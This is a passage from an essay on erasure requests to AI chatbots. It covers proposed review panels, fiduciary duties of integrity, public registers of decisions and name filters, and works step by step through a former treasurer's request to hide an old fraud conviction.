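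Courts do have the great advantage that they can hear from people who want the information kept. In *Hurbain*, a publisher defended the article before the judges, and sixteen press and free-expression bodies supported him. The record of the treasurer's conviction is unlikely to attract such defenders.

A panel could fill that gap. The advisory council Google convened in 2014 included academics, media producers and regulators, but it helped set criteria and did not decide individual requests. Britain's advisory council on government files is closer to such a panel. It includes historians and archivists, and advises on whether departments may keep old records closed. A comparable panel for AI models would need members who understand privacy and machine learning, and an advocate to argue for readers in every case.

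No panel could hear every request. Google received about 178,000 in the year to 16 February 2025, or some 3,400 a week. But fewer than 2% of requests since 2016 have come from officials and politicians, so a panel that took only those would have about 60 a week. It would also need to hear some cases about private people who took part in important events, and chatbots might attract more requests than Google does, but several small panels could probably manage.

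The work could be divided among all five. Legislatures would write the criteria in public. Developers would decide plain cases, such as a home address, a child's shoplifting or an invented crime, and send anything about official conduct or a significant public event to the panel. Either side could appeal to the data protection authority and then to a court. This arrangement depends on a legislature and courts that the government can't direct. A government that wants events forgotten could use an official panel to censor them, and the panel's archivists would make the censorship look respectable.

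### A duty of integrity

Some scholars would change the duties of AI companies rather than have someone else decide. Shur-Ofry recommends making these companies "memory fiduciaries", a concept from earlier work with Guy Pessach. A fiduciary is someone, such as a trustee or a doctor, whom the law requires to be loyal to people who have to trust them. The legal scholar Jack Balkin had applied the fiduciary idea to companies that hold personal data. *Robotic Collective Memory* (Shur-Ofry and Pessach, 2020) extends it to anyone who uses AI to pass on a shared past.

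Their main example is a virtual version of Pinchas Gutter, a Holocaust survivor. Visitors ask questions aloud, and software picks a reply from answers that Gutter recorded. He has to trust the museum not to misrepresent him, and visitors have to trust that they are hearing what he said. The museum therefore owes duties to both, and Shur-Ofry and Pessach propose four: to tell people that they are dealing with AI, to explain how the system works and what material it draws on, to protect it from tampering, and to act with integrity. Integrity allows editorial choices, such as which survivors to record, but forbids distorting the material or knowingly departing from accepted historical facts, for example by using the recordings to deny the Holocaust.

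In the treasurer's case, the duty of integrity would rule out answering that the treasurer had retired honourably, and the duty to explain could require the developer to disclose that it leaves out some old convictions. Neither duty determines whether the developer should leave out this conviction. The proposal also offers little help to the treasurer, because the treasurer is neither a contributor nor a reader.

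Lina Khan and David Pozen argue, against Balkin's original idea, that a company can't be loyal to its users while it also serves its shareholders. Shur-Ofry and Pessach reply that the conflict is milder for organisations that preserve memory, because they usually see themselves as serving the public. This reply is convincing for a museum but much less so for a company selling a general chatbot. Shur-Ofry has since conceded that leaving collective memory to the market may fail, because private AI companies have no incentive to give robust access to diverse sources.

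Free speech raises a harder problem. They argue that helping to shape collective memory is itself a form of free expression, so reasonable duties that protect it are compatible with the US Constitution. An American company would surely contest this, because a duty not to depart from accepted history regulates the content of its answers.

They concede that borderline cases will arise, and would decide who is covered by what an organisation does, regardless of whether it is public or private. A chatbot that explains both the Vietnam War and soup recipes is a very large borderline case. Somebody would also have to decide which facts are accepted, a role China's regulator would willingly take. Limiting the duty to *knowing* distortion helps, since a developer could not breach it by reporting that historians disagree.

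The duty is worth having as a minimum standard. It would make the false answer about Liu Xiaobo unlawful if a developer had arranged it, whoever gave the order. But a court would enforce the duty only after the event, and somebody would first have to notice that the answer was false.

### Safeguards for any decider

The EDPB recommends that controllers write down their reasons when they rely on an exception to refuse a request. Whoever decides a request should also record the reasons for granting it, since nobody else is likely to question that decision. A page would be enough if it covered the evidence, the criteria and the milder measures considered. The Belgian appeal court in *Hurbain* never compared anonymisation with a noindex tag, and a form with a box for this comparison would have made the omission obvious.

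A public register of these decisions would have an entry for each contested request, including refusals, so it would go further than a change note for a new model version. Researchers could then see whether mayors' requests were granted more often than clerks'. Google's case about the South American events shows that an entry can be informative without a name, but Google chooses which cases to publish, so researchers can't use them to compare success rates.

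An entry in the register, like a change note, can identify someone even without a name. The public entry should therefore give only the country, the broad type of office and the age of the conviction to the nearest decade or so, and the register should publish entries in batches. A sealed version would hold the details for courts and approved researchers. Blackmailers would want this list of people with something to hide, so a court or national archive should keep it, not the developer.

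Showing the same notice in every chatbot answer about a private person also avoids identifying anyone, though users will soon stop reading it. The notice would be most useful on lists of names.

An appeal needs a deadline and a person who must answer, so a complaints form like Grokipedia's is not an appeal. Both sides must be able to appeal, and either the panel's advocate or the newspaper whose report is at issue could do so for the readers. Telling the newspaper is risky, because it may run a story about the request, as Techdirt did about Thomas Goolnik's. The panel could ask the newspaper to keep the request confidential until the panel has decided, but many editors would refuse, and the panel should then rely on the advocate.

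Decisions about erasure also go out of date, so a panel could make a measure expire, perhaps after five years, unless the person it protects renews it. This suits a filter, which a developer can switch off, but not the removal of information from a model's weights. Some measures should have no expiry date, because it would be cruel to make someone hiding from a violent former partner renew the protection of their address.

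Competition between models is the only safeguard here that does not need an official. It worked well against the Chinese restrictions, because American models answered almost all of the questions that Chinese models refused. But it only helps people who can reach a competitor, and China has blocked ChatGPT since February 2023. It is also weaker against lawful requests, because the treasurer can send the same letter to every company. If the companies shared one list of removals, a mistake by one would spread to all of them. That might be acceptable for home addresses, but before removing information about officials' conduct, each company should have to decide for itself or obtain a ruling from the panel.

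### The treasurer's request, step by step

No such panel exists yet, but the treasurer's request shows how one could work. Suppose the treasurer has held no public post since 1996 and has a letter from an employer who withdrew a job offer after asking a chatbot about the treasurer.

On the first day, the developer confirms the treasurer's identity and enters the question that makes the model mention the conviction. It turns on a temporary filter for questions that contain little more than the treasurer's name. The EDPB suggests restricting the use of data in this way while a controller considers a request. Because the case concerns official conduct, the developer sends it to the panel within a week.

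The advocate for the public spends the next two weeks checking the facts. The court confirms that the treasurer was convicted and has served the sentence. Checking with the court also protects the panel against forged papers. The town archive confirms that the judgment and the 1996 newspaper survive and that residents can see them. If these records hadn't survived, the panel would have needed to be far more careful, because the chatbot might have been the only easy way to learn of the fraud.

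The panel then applies the seven criteria from *Hurbain*. The European Court of Human Rights wrote them for press archives, so the last one needs to address the freedom of readers instead of the freedom of the press.

| Criterion | The panel's finding | Favours |
|---|---|---|
| Nature of the information | An official stole public money | Keeping it |
| Time elapsed | Thirty years, compared with sixteen when G. first asked | The treasurer |
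| Contemporary interest | High for questions about the town's finances, low for questions about a neighbour | Depends on the question |
| Whether the person is well known, and later conduct | Known locally in 1996, private ever since | The treasurer, slightly |
| Harm from continued availability | A lost job offer, with evidence | The treasurer |
| Accessibility | Anyone can ask the chatbot free of charge, while the court file takes a visit | The treasurer |
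| Impact on readers' freedom | Small for a narrow filter, serious for a removal from the weights | A narrow filter |

Most rows favour the treasurer, but they should not simply be counted, because an official's theft from the public is a strong reason to keep the information available. The *Hurbain* judges also required the least restrictive measure that works, and here a narrow filter would probably deal with most of the harm.

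The panel orders the filter to stay but refuses to order removal from the weights, because removal might damage the model's answers about the council and would also hide the fraud from residents who ask about it. When someone types only the treasurer's name, the chatbot does not mention the conviction. When someone asks what happened to the town's money in the 1990s, it reports the fraud, the treasurer's name and the date, adds that the treasurer has served the sentence, and links to a source. If a user asks whether the treasurer has a criminal record, the chatbot truthfully replies, as it does about every private person, that it does not report old convictions, which doesn't reveal whether the treasurer has one. The filter checks an answer's claims about the treasurer instead of blocking the name, so it avoids the worst faults of the ChatGPT name block.

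The treasurer can appeal if this lets a neighbour find too much. The advocate can also appeal, and might argue that an employer hiring a bookkeeper deserves to know about the conviction. The panel would answer that employers who need criminal records should use the official checks, which have rules about how far back they go. National law on spent convictions could also require a stricter result than the panel's.

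The treasurer receives the written decision in the sixth week, which is within the GDPR's limit for complex cases as long as the developer tells the treasurer about the extension during the first month. The public entry records that a former local official asked a developer to remove a conviction more than 20 years old for an offence in office. It also records that the panel refused removal but allowed a filter on searches by name, which expires in five years or if the person seeks public office.

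### If the treasurer runs for mayor

The treasurer might instead send the same request, with the same letter from the employer, while standing for mayor of the same town.

The conviction is still thirty years old, and the harm to the treasurer's job prospects remains real. But the contemporary interest is no longer low for any question about the treasurer, because as mayor they would again be responsible for the town's money. The treasurer has also chosen to seek voters' attention and is no longer a private person. The panel should not protect a candidate from losing votes over a past theft. The effect on readers' freedom also grows, since even a narrow filter would now hide the conviction from voters who look up the candidates by name.

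The panel should refuse both the removal and the filter. It should also refuse the temporary filter, because otherwise a candidate could hide a conviction until after polling day by filing a request a month beforehand. When a voter asks about the candidate, the chatbot should mention the conviction along with its date, the completed sentence and whatever the treasurer has done since. The treasurer is entitled to that context, and a voter may well decide that thirty honest years matter more. This approach is consistent with Google's practice of rarely delisting pages for politicians.

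If the panel had granted the filter in an earlier year, the candidacy would end it. The simplest way to notice a candidacy is for the holder of the sealed register to compare it with the official list of candidates when nominations close. The developer can then switch off the filter the same day. If the developer had instead removed the conviction from the weights, it would have to rely on a web search finding the 1996 report, or wait for the next retraining, which might come after the election.

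If the treasurer loses and returns to private life, the panel could consider a new filter. But the local newspaper may have reported the conviction again during the campaign. That report would be part of the history of the election, and the panel would have to count the years from then.
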